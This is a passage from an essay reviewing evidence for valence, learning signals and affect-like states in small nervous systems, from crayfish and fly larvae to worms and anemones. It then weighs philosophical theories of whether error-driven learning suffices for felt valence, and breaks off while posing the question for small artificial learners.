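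The table runs roughly from larger nervous systems to smaller ones. "Shown" means that experiments directly demonstrate the ingredient, "likely" means that the evidence favours it, and "unclear" means that other explanations fit the evidence about as well. "Open" means only that none of the studies described here tested for it.

| Animal | Responds to good and bad | Associative learning | Modulatory teaching signal | Prediction error | Lasting affect-like state |
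|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crayfish | Shown | Open | Open | Open | Likely |
| Adult flies, bees and crickets | Shown | Shown | Shown | Likely | Likely |
| Sea slug *Aplysia* (about 20,000 neurons) | Shown | Shown | Likely | Open | Unclear |
| Fruit fly larva (about 12,000) | Shown | Shown | Shown | Open | Open |
| Box jellyfish (about 4,000 around its eyes) | Shown | Shown | Open | Open | Open |
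| Sea anemone (a loose net of neurons) | Shown | Shown | Open | Open | Open |
| *C. elegans* (302) | Shown | Shown | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Single cells (none) | Shown | Disputed | Not applicable | Open | Open |

Fossat and colleagues (2014) stressed crayfish with electric fields and then put them in an underwater maze with lit and dark arms. The stressed animals avoided the lit arms, and their brains contained more serotonin. Injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish produced the same avoidance, and chlordiazepoxide, a drug for human anxiety, abolished it in both cases. The state outlasted the shocks and changed an unrelated choice, so it meets two of the main criteria for an affect-like state. It involved serotonin, whereas insect learning involves dopamine and octopamine.

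### The fruit fly larva

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a newly hatched fruit fly larva in *The connectome of an insect brain*. They counted 3,016 neurons, including those that bring signals in from the body, and about 548,000 synapses. The rest of the larva's roughly 12,000 neurons are outside the brain.

The fruit fly larva learns about smells with a smaller version of the adult's circuit. Weber, Vogt and colleagues (2025) report in *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* that each side has 21 sensory neurons that detect odours, 35 projection neurons that carry the signals inwards, and about 110 Kenyon cells that receive them. Another 17 neurons supply modulatory signals, and eight of these release dopamine. The total is about 183 neurons per side, not counting the output neurons or the parts of the brain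 that detect sugar and harm.

Four of the eight dopamine neurons signal sugar, and the other four mainly signal punishment. When Weber and colleagues recorded calcium activity in larvae tasting salt and sugar, strong salt excited three of the punishment neurons but not the fourth, DAN-f1. But activating DAN-f1 with light can replace a punishment in training, and earlier work had shown that it responds when experimenters stimulate the larva's damage-sensing neurons. The punishment neurons thus signal harm jointly, although laboratories assign them different roles. *A pair of dopaminergic neurons DAN-c1 mediate Drosophila larval aversive olfactory learning* emphasises DAN-c1, which responded to sugar as well as salt in Weber's recordings. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that activating a single type of dopamine neuron, DAN-i1, can act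 as a reward.

It is harder to tell what a larva learns from one punishment neuron. Experimenters usually compare larvae that smelled an odour while light activated the neuron with larvae that smelled it at a different time. Suppose the first group ends with a preference of 0.3 for the odour and the second with 0.5. The first group may have learned to avoid the odour, or the second may have learned to like it. If control larvae, whose neurons respond less strongly to the light, also score 0.3, then the first group has learned nothing, and the second has learned to like an odour that was never present when the neuron was active, as if it predicted safety.

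*Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* reports this pattern for each of three punishment neurons. Activating two of them together, DAN-f1 and DAN-g1, produced memories of both safety and punishment. The effects of single neurons were small, and the researchers pooled several experiments to detect them. If the result is right, one dopamine neuron on each side is enough for a larva to learn something, but a memory of punishment may require at least two.

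Nobody has yet shown that these neurons signal errors, but the brain has plenty of the feedback that Jürgensen's model relies on. Winding and colleagues found that the brain circuits with the most feedback loops involve the modulatory and output neurons of the learning centre.

### Rewarding a movement in a sea slug

In the fly's mushroom body, dopamine gives value to cues and does not reinforce particular movements, but particular movements can be reinforced in the sea slug *Aplysia*. *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning* describes an experiment on clusters of neurons removed from the slug. These clusters still produce the bursts of activity that would normally move the slug's mouthparts, and some bursts match the pattern for swallowing food.

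Whenever a swallowing pattern occurred, the researchers stimulated a dopamine-rich nerve that normally helps to signal food. Each preparation had a partner that received the same stimulation at the same moments, whatever its own neurons were doing. After training, the rate of swallowing patterns had risen by a median of 0.27 per minute in the first group and 0.10 in the partners (p = 0.03, seven preparations in each group). There was no significant difference between the groups for other patterns (p = 0.94). The larger increase in swallowing patterns therefore depended on the stimulation following those patterns.

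This matches one item on Williams's list, that a positive state motivates an animal to repeat what it is doing. But the tissue had no mouth and received no food, so a reward signal can strengthen an action without anything for the animal to taste or like. Stimulating a nerve can release chemicals other than dopamine, so the experiment doesn't prove that dopamine alone was responsible. It also doesn't show whether the signal would shrink as the reward became predictable.

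*Aplysia* also learns about cues. *Functional Organization and Adaptability of a Decision-Making Network in Aplysia* describes how pairing a touch on the lips with food makes the touch more likely to trigger a feeding movement, because the touch pathway gains influence over the neurons that start and select the movement.

Learning about harm can change several kinds of behaviour at once. Veit (2022), in *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness*, reviews experiments that paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock. Later, the smell alone made the slugs freeze and stop feeding, and a light touch in its presence made them withdraw and escape. This resembles fear, but the changes appeared when the smell did, so they may be a learned response with several parts rather than a lasting state.

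Injury has a more persistent effect, leaving slugs unusually sensitive for a long time. Veit suggests this sensitivity evolved because a sea slug is soft and cannot tend its wounds but heals well, so it benefits from staying cautious until it has healed. An insect often cannot repair its hard body and would gain less from such caution. It would help to know whether an injured slug also becomes more hesitant about something unrelated to touch, such as an unfamiliar food.

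Other molluscs suggest that the teaching signal need not be dopamine. According to *Impairment of the serotonergic neurons underlying reinforcement elicits extinction*, stimulating a single serotonin neuron in a land snail while activating the inputs to its withdrawal circuit strengthened the circuit's responses to those inputs, which suggests that one neuron can carry the reinforcing signal. In 1981, Sahley and colleagues reported blocking in the garden slug *Limax*, which is evidence that slugs take predictions into account. The open cell for *Aplysia* therefore does not mean that molluscs in general lack this ability.

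### Learning without a central brain

The Caribbean box jellyfish hunts among mangrove roots and has to avoid swimming into them. It has four sense organs called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons, according to Science News Explores' *These jellyfish can learn without brains*. The jellyfish gets better at avoiding obstacles by combining what it sees with the feel of a collision, and this learning takes place in the rhopalia. Jan Bielecki, one of the researchers, concludes that learning may not need "a very complex nervous system".

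Sea anemones are cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, and have only a diffuse net of neurons. In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) gave anemones 20 pairings of light with a weak electric shock over 50 minutes. The shock makes an anemone pull in its tentacles. Ten minutes after training, the researchers presented the light alone.

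| Training | Animals that retracted in the light |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

Shocks can make an animal more reactive to every stimulus, but the last row shows that this did not happen here. An automated analysis of additional animals counted only clear contractions and gave lower figures but a similar gap, 49% against 24%.

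The signal that drives learning in the anemone is unknown. Goulty, Botton-Amiot and colleagues (2023), in *The monoaminergic system is a bilaterian innovation*, compared genes from 47 animal species. Most of the genes for making, transporting and detecting dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals seem to have arisen in the ancestors of the bilaterians, the large group that includes insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates. Anemones are cnidarians, which branched off earlier. However, *The genetic factors of bilaterian evolution* cites chemical and functional evidence that cnidarians use dopamine and serotonin, though nobody has clearly identified the receptors.

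An anemone might not need a modulator for this task. The shock makes it contract, and the light is on at the same time during training, so a plain Hebbian rule could link the light to the contraction. The anemone would then contract in response to the light as if it had learned that the light was dangerous, even though no punishment signal had reached its synapses. The jellyfish is harder to explain this way because it learns to avoid collisions rather than just repeating its reaction to them.

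### The worm's two systems

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and every normal adult hermaphrodite has the same 302 neurons. It can learn about smells, salt and temperature, usually with food as the reward or hunger as the punishment. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* points out that avoiding starvation differs from avoiding a cue that predicts pain, so these experiments are not directly equivalent to shock training in flies.

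Dopamine contributes to this learning. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* reviews a task in which worms found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze for five trials, then chose between the arms for five more trials without food. Mutants that make too little dopamine behaved normally while the food was there but chose the correct arm less often afterwards. In another task, a pleasant smell became less attractive to worms after they smelled it without food. The mutants learned this poorly, and giving them dopamine helped.

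These results don't establish that dopamine is the teaching signal. The mutants lack dopamine during both training and testing, so they might have trouble storing the memory, recalling it or acting on it. Worms without one dopamine receptor also responded abnormally to the food itself. *Neural mechanisms of dopamine function in learning and memory in Caenorhabditis elegans* adds that dopamine is necessary for habituation, in which a worm gradually stops reacting to a repeated harmless stimulus without any reward or punishment.

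Octopamine seems to adjust how readily the worm learns. Worms that went hungry for an hour before training were better at learning to associate a smell with something unpleasant. When researchers reduced levels of an octopamine receptor in one type of sensory neuron, the hour of hunger no longer helped (*Hungry for Knowledge*, 2025). Speeding up learning in a hungry worm is a different role from signaling whether an outcome was good or bad.

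Blocking can be a sign of learning from prediction error, and Merritt and colleagues reported it in *C. elegans* in 2019, using a smell and a salt as the two cues. However, their work with mutants suggested that the worms stored a memory of the second cue but failed to recall it. An animal that learns from prediction error should not form much of that memory. Blocking in the worm may therefore come from competition between memories, the explanation that Mizunami and colleagues tried to exclude in crickets.

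*Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (Tee, Young and colleagues, 2023) reports that worms crawling slowly on a patch of food sped up two- or threefold when exposed to alternating current at 30 volts. They kept moving fast for about a minute and a half after a shock of only five seconds, so the current was not simply driving their muscles. The effect faded after five or six minutes of continuous shock but lasted much longer with repeated short shocks, which is evidence that tiredness did not cause the fading.

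Tee and colleagues suggest that the worms' response to electric shock is a form of emotion, possibly akin to fear. The response persists, and a stronger shock can prolong it. The worms also ignored food, which normally slows them down, and the researchers take this as a sign of negative valence. However, the evidence that the response scales with the shock is mixed. At 75 volts most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up only afterwards, and a full minute at that voltage produced no increase in speed. Ignoring food is also consistent with arousal without negative valence.

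The evidence that the state generalises is weak. Tee and colleagues argue that a shock changes the worm's response to food, an entirely different stimulus. But the worm, like the flies that left their food when shadows passed over, may just be fleeing, and it can't flee and stop to eat at the same time.

Mutant worms that could not make normal amounts of dopamine, serotonin or octopamine fled almost normally. Mutants with a fault in processing neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, reacted less strongly at first to the weaker shock but stayed fast for much longer. If the worm's response is modelled as a leaky integrator, as Gibson's group did for flies, neuropeptides seem to control the leak. Worms learn poorly without dopamine, but their longest-lasting response to harm hardly depends on it.

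### Cells that approach and avoid

Behavioural valence needs no neurons, since even an amoeba follows chemical gradients towards food. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) counts valence among six basic computations that any adaptive system must perform, and defines it as evaluating whether something is favourable to the system's survival. This theoretical proposal is broad enough to cover almost anything that moves towards what it needs.

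Such an evaluation can be very simple, as it is in bacteria. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. If the concentration of a nutrient has risen over the last few seconds, it tumbles less. In effect, the cell subtracts the recent level from the present one and changes its behavior according to the sign of the result. This looks like a prediction error, with the recent past as the prediction. But the bacterium doesn't link the nutrient to any other cue, and it will respond to the same gradient in much the same way next time. Botton-Amiot and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether any single cell can form associations.

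### Do the ingredients come together?

Some of these parts depend on others. An animal cannot learn that a smell predicts harm unless harm affects it in some way, and it cannot learn from prediction errors without storing predictions. But an animal that learned nothing could still have a lasting affect-like state, because a leaky integrator that affected several kinds of behaviour would be enough.

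Experiments on the worm and the crayfish suggest that the state and the learning signal can use different chemistry. Bees are a partial exception, since a dopamine blocker removed the effect of unexpected sugar. The evidence for separation concerns mechanisms. No experiment in the table shows that an animal with neurons lacks any of the five ingredients, and most animals may have all five.

A single minimum architecture is hard to defend because animals learn with different structures. An insect larva uses a mushroom body, the sea slug uses the neurons that control its mouth, and the jellyfish uses the tissue around its eyes. Each has a place where information about a cue or an action meets information about an outcome, but the layout differs, and the chemistry probably does too. Each ingredient may also have its own minimum. The minimum for associative learning is at most 302 neurons, but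 nobody knows how much lower it is. The smallest nervous system with good evidence of learning from prediction errors is that of an adult insect.

Neuron count is also a poor predictor of how many cells in a row of the table are open. The worm *C. elegans* has less than a tenth as many neurons as the jellyfish but fewer open cells, mainly because it is a standard laboratory animal with large collections of mutants. The cnidarian rows would have looked different before 2023, when the jellyfish and anemone experiments appeared. A 2021 review, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, concluded that cnidarians do not learn by association, since most attempts to show it had failed and nobody had replicated the one positive report it mentions.

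Even a careful test can miss an ability if the conditions are wrong. Fly larvae that have learned to associate an odour with bitter quinine avoid the odour only if quinine is present during the test, presumably because otherwise they have nothing to escape. In a test without quinine, they would appear to have learned nothing.

The open question about the worm's state would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train worms to associate one smell with food and another with hunger, shock half of them, wait until their speed returned to normal, and then offer a mixture of the two smells. If the shocked worms avoided the mixture more than the unshocked worms, but still approached the food smell, they would be showing the same kind of bias as shaken bees, with only 302 neurons.

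## Is error-driven learning enough for felt valence?

If shocked worms did avoid the ambiguous mixture, that would be evidence of an affect-like state in 302 neurons, but not evidence that the worms felt anything. That conclusion would also require a theory of which functions come with feeling. Berg proposes a simple one, in which the signed error that drives learning is itself the feeling. If this is right, a fly that learns from errors feels pleasure and displeasure, and so would a worm that learned the same way. But a fly that has come to expect a shock poses a problem for the theory, and the evidence for it comes mostly from people, whose brains do much more than learn from errors.

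### The case for identity

Berg starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Berg then argues that a learner needs an evaluation with a sign as well as a size, because an error of 0.3 alone doesn't show which way to adjust a program's settings. Felt valence seems to have the same structure as this signed evaluation. Both are positive or negative, come in degrees, depend on the animal's goals, and lead it to repeat or avoid what it did.

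Berg argues from a shared structure to an identity by comparing valence with heat. Physicists came to regard heat as molecular motion, rather than as a separate property that always accompanies it, because a second property would have explained nothing. No single experiment refuted the two-property view. Berg likewise thinks that anyone who separates signed evaluation from felt valence should have to explain why. Berg also finds the alternative hard to describe. An animal that registers an outcome as bad, represents it as a step away from its goal and learns to avoid it already seems to be in a negative state, and it is unclear what would remain if one took away only the feeling.

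The supporting evidence comes from cases in which the stimulus stays the same but a change in evaluation changes the feeling. Cool water is pleasant to an overheated person and unpleasant to a chilled one. Berg gives most weight to an experiment by Bingel and colleagues, in which participants received the same painful heat and the same concentration of the painkiller remifentanil throughout. Positive expectations doubled the drug's benefit, and negative expectations abolished it. These results fit the identity between evaluation and feeling, but they would also occur if evaluation were only one cause of feeling.

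The comparison with heat is weaker than it looks. Molecular motion explains what heat does, such as why gases expand and ice melts, but nobody can yet explain why a negative error should hurt. It is also fairly easy to find things that share the structure of felt valence. A company's profit is positive or negative, comes in degrees, depends on the company's goals, and leads managers to repeat or abandon what they did, yet few people would conclude that the company feels its profits.

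A learner can need signed errors without representing anything as good or bad. If a forecaster predicts 20°C and the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the error is +3. If the forecast had been 26°C, the error would have been −3. The two mistakes are equally bad, and the sign shows only which way to correct the forecast. In learning from reward, the sign does distinguish better from worse, so the argument from signed errors to valence applies at most to learners of that kind. A fly that computes errors about sugar and shock would be one of them.

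Berg's restriction to systems that learn keeps thermostats from counting as conscious, but it undermines the earlier argument. A thermostat's error has a size, a sign and a relation to a goal. If all this can occur without feeling, signed evaluation without feeling is easy to describe.

Learning must therefore make the difference, but it isn't obvious why. A thermostat that also shifted its switching point slightly after each error would make the same comparison as before, and only the later effects would differ. If a drug stopped every synapse in a fly from changing but left its dopamine neurons responding normally, then on Berg's view the next shock would not feel bad to the fly. This could be true, but the arguments from sign and structure give no reason to believe it.

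### Evaluation that people do not notice

Some experiments on people come close to requiring us to treat evaluation and feeling as separate, though according to Berg no observation does. Pober's *Non-Experiential Evaluation* reviews work by Winkielman and colleagues, who showed participants happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The participants reported no change in how they felt. But when they were then offered a fruit drink, thirsty participants poured themselves more than controls did after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, participants took only a sip and rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces.

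Pober also describes an experiment in which people performed a task for money but were shown the amount only subliminally. Larger amounts still produced more activity in brain areas linked to motivation and a stronger skin response. Pober concludes that the brain can evaluate things, and learn what they are worth, without any conscious experience of doing so.

Berg could reply that the happy faces may have caused a faint pleasure that the participants overlooked. The paper already distinguishes, for other reasons, between having an experience and being able to reflect on it. But the evidence for the identity also depends on self-reports, including those in a study of happiness that researchers replicated in more than 18,000 participants. If people can feel pleasure while sincerely reporting no change, their reports are weaker evidence both for and against the identity.

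The separation of wanting from liking is another apparent exception, since rats that have lost most of their dopamine still react to sugar as if they like it. Berg answers that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. On this account, dopamine errors correspond to the pull of something the animal wants, and activity in the opioid hotspots to the pleasure of consuming it. The drug results in bumblebees are compatible with this answer. But Berg leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal or only a more primitive assessment of the taste. If liking is only the primitive assessment, then some felt pleasure is not a prediction error, and the identity is false as stated. That would leave only the much weaker claim that some kind of evaluation is always felt.

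### When the fly expects the shock

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly pairs a smell with a shock of value −1, and the fly learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.5. The last column of the table shows how far each outcome falls short of a goal of no shock.

| Trial | Outcome | Prediction before | Prediction error | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
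| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.998 | −0.002 | −1 |
| 11 (no shock) | 0 | −0.999 | +0.999 | 0 |

If felt valence is the prediction error, the tenth shock should feel about one five-hundredth as bad as the first, even though the fly's tendency to avoid the smell is close to its maximum by then. The result for trial 11 is more plausible, since the absence of an expected shock might well feel like relief.

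The temporal-difference rule helps a little because it moves the negative error to the moment when the smell appears. That moment could feel bad, but the expected shock still produces no error. A weekly injection still hurts a patient who knows exactly what it is like, though by the same reasoning the needle should cause no unpleasant feeling. The happiness study that Berg cites found that people's ratings followed both their recent expectations of reward and their errors.

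One solution is to identify valence with learned value. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses a cup of coffee to explain how value differs from reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is not, but it has value because it leads to the coffee. Similarly, the trained smell does the fly no harm, but it has negative value because it predicts a shock. If felt valence is value, the smell can feel bad for as long as the fly smells it, which fits the fly's avoidance much better.

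Pober points out that a feeling occurs at a particular time, which is a problem for this solution because a stored value persists even when the animal isn't using it. The fly might feel the value only when the smell activates it, as Kenyon cells drive the output neurons, but then the feeling would belong to the activity of the output neurons and not to the dopamine that drove the learning. The output neurons would respond in the same way in a fly whose synapses could no longer change, so that fly would have the feeling without the learning, which Berg rules out.

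The other solution is to give "error" a wider meaning. Berg does this by saying that an expected penalty feels bad because it thwarts a goal. The last column of the table shows this wider error, by which the shock is equally bad on every trial. But a learner can't use this error to correct its predictions. If the fly changed its prediction by half the distance from the goal each time, the prediction would go from −0.5 to −1, then −1.5, then −2, and the fly would soon expect far worse shocks than it had ever received. To predict correctly, the fly has to subtract its current prediction from the shock it receives, so the error disappears once the prediction is right.

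Berg also writes that feeling is "the signal that drives the learning" and that without learning there is no feeling. By the tenth trial, the fly has almost nothing left to learn, so this implies that the shock hardly feels bad, while the passage about thwarted goals implies that it still feels bad. The two can be reconciled if an evaluation is felt whenever it occurs in a system that can learn, even if it changes nothing at the time.

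That view is coherent and accounts for the expected shock, but prediction no longer plays any part in it. A dopamine neuron that fired at every shock without subtracting a prediction would qualify, and the fly's feelings would not depend on whether blocking occurs or how its neurons respond when a reward fails to arrive. The identity is now only a claim about outcomes and goals, and the mathematics of prediction errors no longer supports it.

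### Value or command

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, separates valence from error, which accounts more naturally for the expected shock. On this view, called evaluativism, valence is the brain's representation of how good or bad something is for the animal. It begins with an appraisal, a quick and often automatic assessment. When a hiker meets a bear, the appraisal raises the heart rate, starts a plan to run or freeze, and produces negative valence, which helps the hiker choose among actions. The brain also uses valence to learn. It compares the valence an outcome produced with the valence it expected, and the difference is the error. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, valence is r and the error is r − V. When a shock is fully expected, the error falls to zero but the valence stays negative, so the shock is still bad.

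Carruthers thinks that almost every animal capable of error-driven learning has valence, including many insects and even snails. But valence need not be conscious. It influences which stimuli get attention and enter consciousness, so it must be able to operate before those stimuli become conscious. A trained fly would therefore very probably have functional valence, but its learning would not show whether that valence is felt.

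The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend the rival view, imperativism, according to which valence is a command. An unpleasant experience contains the instruction "less of me!" and a pleasant one contains "more of me!", where "me" refers to the experience itself. This directly explains why pain makes people act. But it does not help establish whether a fly feels anything, because a command about an experience presupposes that the experience exists.

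Another objection to imperativism is that it may demand too much of an insect, since the command refers to a mental state and perhaps only humans can represent mental states. Carruthers doubts that this is a deep problem, because an instruction can refer to an experience without using any concept of experience. A better objection is that the command can't be all there is to valence. Valence also carries information about what is good or bad for the animal, which explains why valence is useful in choosing and learning.

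Activating the fly's output neurons makes flies approach or withdraw, so these neurons look more like commands than representations. But on Carruthers's account the urge to act is separate from valence, even though one appraisal produces both. The larvae that act on a quinine memory only when quinine is present show some sign of a similar separation. Their memory seems closer to a stored value, which they act on when that could help, than to a simple command to retreat.

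### Theories that ask for more than learning

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein base their case for insect feeling on an integrated model of the world from the moving animal's own point of view, rather than on learning. They argue that such a model is sufficient for subjective experience. The midbrain produces it in vertebrates, and they attribute it in insects largely to the central complex, the region that includes the fly's compass.

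On this theory, a fly that could learn nothing would still have experience, while a mushroom body in a dish would have none, however well it computed errors. The theory doesn't explain why any of the fly's experience should be pleasant or unpleasant, because a model of where things are is neither good nor bad in itself. It would need a separate account of valence. The mushroom body's signals might supply the valence if they reach the model.

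The human evidence for the midbrain theory is disputed. Much of it comes from children born with severe damage to the cerebral cortex, who may still turn towards objects and seem to recognise people. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that these children often have some cortex left. Blindsight is also hard to reconcile with the theory. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess better than chance about what is there. Their midbrain is intact but apparently does not give them visual experience of it.

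Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look to a richer kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of cues and new sequences of actions, link events separated by a gap in time, build further associations on those it already has, and readily revise the value of a cue. They regard this ability as a marker of the whole set of capacities needed for minimal consciousness. A program that adjusts two numbers according to signed errors would not qualify. Flies can link events across a gap in time and reverse what they have learned, so they meet at least some of the criteria.

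*Consciousness*, a 2025 paper, extends the model to motivation. It proposes that animals with unlimited associative learning find exploration rewarding in itself and feel a pleasurable desire as they explore, because exploring leads to useful knowledge. The value of that knowledge is a good reason for evolution to reinforce exploration, but it is less clear why the reinforcement should be felt, since an unfelt reward signal could apparently produce the same behaviour.

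Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman start from this question in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*. They argue that withdrawal, motivation, later aversion and identifying which earlier actions led to harm all require only information. A self-driving car could learn to avoid danger in these ways without feeling anything, so if felt pain has a function of its own, it must be something else.

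Kolodny and colleagues adapt an idea from biology, that a signal is more likely to be honest if it is costly to send. They suppose that several processes in the brain, which they call actors, compete to control the body, each promoting its own plan. To take part, an actor must pay a cost from an account that reflects how well its confidence has been justified so far. In an invented example, each bid costs 2 points and each success earns 3. Over ten bids, an actor that succeeds nine times gains 7 points, while one that succeeds three times loses 11 and soon has too few points to bid. On this hypothesis, pain is the paying of the cost. Someone who reaches into brambles for blackberries feels the thorns as the cost of continuing, and afterwards the brain weighs the fruit against that cost and against its original confidence.

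Kolodny and colleagues stress that the reserves held by competing plans are distinct from reward prediction errors, so a fly could learn from signed errors and have no pain in this sense. They locate the competition in loops that connect the cortex and the basal ganglia in vertebrates. A fly might have an equivalent, since its output neurons promote different actions, but to show this, researchers would need to find neurons whose activity tracks each plan's reserves and shows those reserves falling when the fly is harmed.

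The hypothesis is open to the same doubt as the theories it is meant to improve on. A short program could run the auction, and making a payment from an account seems to be as much a matter of information as correcting a prediction. Kolodny and colleagues explain why the payment should be felt by appealing to a separate theory, which equates experience with certain patterns in how a system's states change over time. They also accept that connecting the assessment of an outcome directly to the actor responsible might work just as well.

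Whether a signal is felt may depend less on the signal itself than on what the rest of the brain does with it. *The value of consciousness* proposes that a signal of good or bad feels like something only when the right kind of system uses it. Its example is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people notice a pain but do not mind it. If so, the same dopamine signal could be felt in one brain and not in another. To apply this to a fly, researchers would have to follow the signal beyond the mushroom body and know what the right kind of system is.

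### Doubts about insect feeling

The biologist Shelley Adamo and the neuroscientist Brian Key were among the critics of Barron and Klein. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016) stated their conclusion in their title, *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*. Klein and Barron (2016) answered the critics in a single paper, *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*.

According to Birch, sceptics often argue that although insects do many impressive things, engineers could build a robot that does the same things, and nobody would think the robot was conscious. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers feeling from clever behaviour alone. It has no force against Berg, who would say that the robot does feel if it learns, so the sceptic needs a reason to think it doesn't.

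Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that a brain feels a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They propose that this awareness depends on a hierarchy of circuits that predict the brain's own sensory processing. They find no such hierarchy for signals of harm in the fly, and conclude that flies cannot feel pain. Both their theory and Berg's require prediction, but theirs requires the fly to predict its own internal activity, not just sugar or shock.

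Key and colleagues aim mainly to show that nobody has yet established that insects feel, and they acknowledge that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of insect wiring may be incomplete. They derive their requirements for feeling from the human cerebral cortex, where injuries can abolish a sensation. Such injuries show what human brains need to feel, but an insect brain might produce feeling differently. *Insect Consciousness* (Overgaard, 2021) argues more broadly that no available method can settle the question by experiment, and that theories disagree about whether consciousness needs particular neural structures at all.

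Birch identifies a dilemma for all these theories. Because people can report what they experience, there is good evidence that a demanding condition, such as having a healthy human brain that broadcasts information widely among its parts, is sufficient for experience. But no other animal meets the full condition. A weaker condition can apply to insects, but the evidence that it is sufficient is weaker, because it has to come from subjects who can't report anything.

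Berg's condition is among the weakest. The people who reported less pain when they expected relief had signed evaluation, but they also had a cortex, a midbrain, attention, memory and language. Their reports show that evaluation matters to feeling in a brain with all these parts, but they are little evidence that evaluation would be enough on its own.

Some very simple systems also learn to avoid things. Birch mentions experiments in which rats' spinal cords learned avoidance after researchers had disconnected them from the brain. If this learning uses a signed error, Berg's theory implies that the spinal cord has feelings that the rat's brain does not share. Birch does not rule this out, but thinks it would be credulous to infer it from the behaviour alone.

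### A handful of neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turned this worry into a general test by looking for the smallest network that would meet each of several proposed criteria for consciousness. If consciousness requires only recurrent processing, in which signals travel back as well as forward, two neurons that excite each other are enough. If it requires neurons to fire in synchrony, three are enough. Seven neurons can settle into the stable states that another theory identifies with consciousness, and can learn and briefly hold information. Nine neurons can score highly on one measure of complexity.

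Few people would call such networks conscious, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that the criteria are incomplete. Anyone who thinks the criteria are complete has to accept that a few neurons can be conscious.

They did not discuss valence, but the test is easy to apply to it. Bennett's first model of the mushroom body still works when cut down to seven neurons: one Kenyon cell for a smell, one neuron each for sugar and shock, an approach neuron, an avoidance neuron and two dopamine neurons. This network could learn to approach or avoid the smell, and its dopamine neurons would respond less to sugar or shock as it became predictable. If error-driven learning is enough for felt valence, then this seven-neuron network would have felt valence.

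Herzog and colleagues dispute the obvious reply that size matters, using the example of a long chain of neurons, each connected only to its neighbours. There is no clear reason why a chain of ten billion should be conscious if a chain of three is not. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) gives the example of a network of millions of neurons that all do the same thing and so behave like one neuron. A defender can appeal to complexity instead, but would have to specify a kind of complexity that nine neurons can't achieve.

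Another reply adds a requirement, such as attention, but small networks can often meet that too. Doerig and colleagues point out that if they can't, the added requirement may explain more about consciousness than the original theory does. For example, if error-driven learning produced feeling only together with an integrated model of the body, we would want to know how much the errors contribute and whether the model would be enough without them.

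The argument doesn't apply to some theories because their criteria are hard to meet. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend a theory in which consciousness requires the brain to tell sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity it has generated itself, and meaningful signals from noise. The result must also reach a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. Seven neurons can't do all this, and it is doubtful that a fly can, so the theory avoids implying that small networks are conscious but probably excludes insects too.

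One can also reject the intuition behind the argument. Herzog and colleagues describe their networks as ones to which "one would not like to assign consciousness", but being reluctant is not evidence that the networks lack consciousness. Berg compares this reluctance with an earlier reluctance to credit insects with intelligence, and suggests that consciousness comes in degrees, with simple learners at the bottom of the scale. The comparison is only partly helpful, because researchers changed their minds about insect intelligence after watching insects solve problems, and no comparable observation could show that seven neurons feel something. Doerig and colleagues note that experiments on consciousness compare conscious and unconscious conditions, such as trials on which people see a picture and trials on which they miss it. Nobody can make this comparison in a network that gives no reports.

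Small networks can be conscious without everything being conscious. Berg's restriction to learners excludes rocks and ordinary thermostats, although *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, a forum post, concludes from the argument that everything is conscious. But if seven neurons can feel, a larger brain contains many groups of neurons that could each feel something, and the theory needs to explain whether they add up to one subject. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each would result in one consciousness, still two, or several new ones.

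In Bennett's first circuit, the errors for reward and punishment never meet at any synapse. A fly that tasted unexpected sugar just as it received an unexpected shock might have one mixed feeling, or two separate ones that nothing in the fly combines. This is a question about the fly's anatomy, and the size and sign of the errors do not determine the answer.

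## What follows for small artificial learners?

A few lines of code could run the seven-neuron version of Bennett's circuit. If that circuit is what gives a fly valence, it is hard to see why the code would not have valence too.

### The parity argument

The argument from fly to program has three premises:

- A fly has valence.
- It has valence because of the learning circuit in its mushroom body.
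- A program can contain the same circuit.

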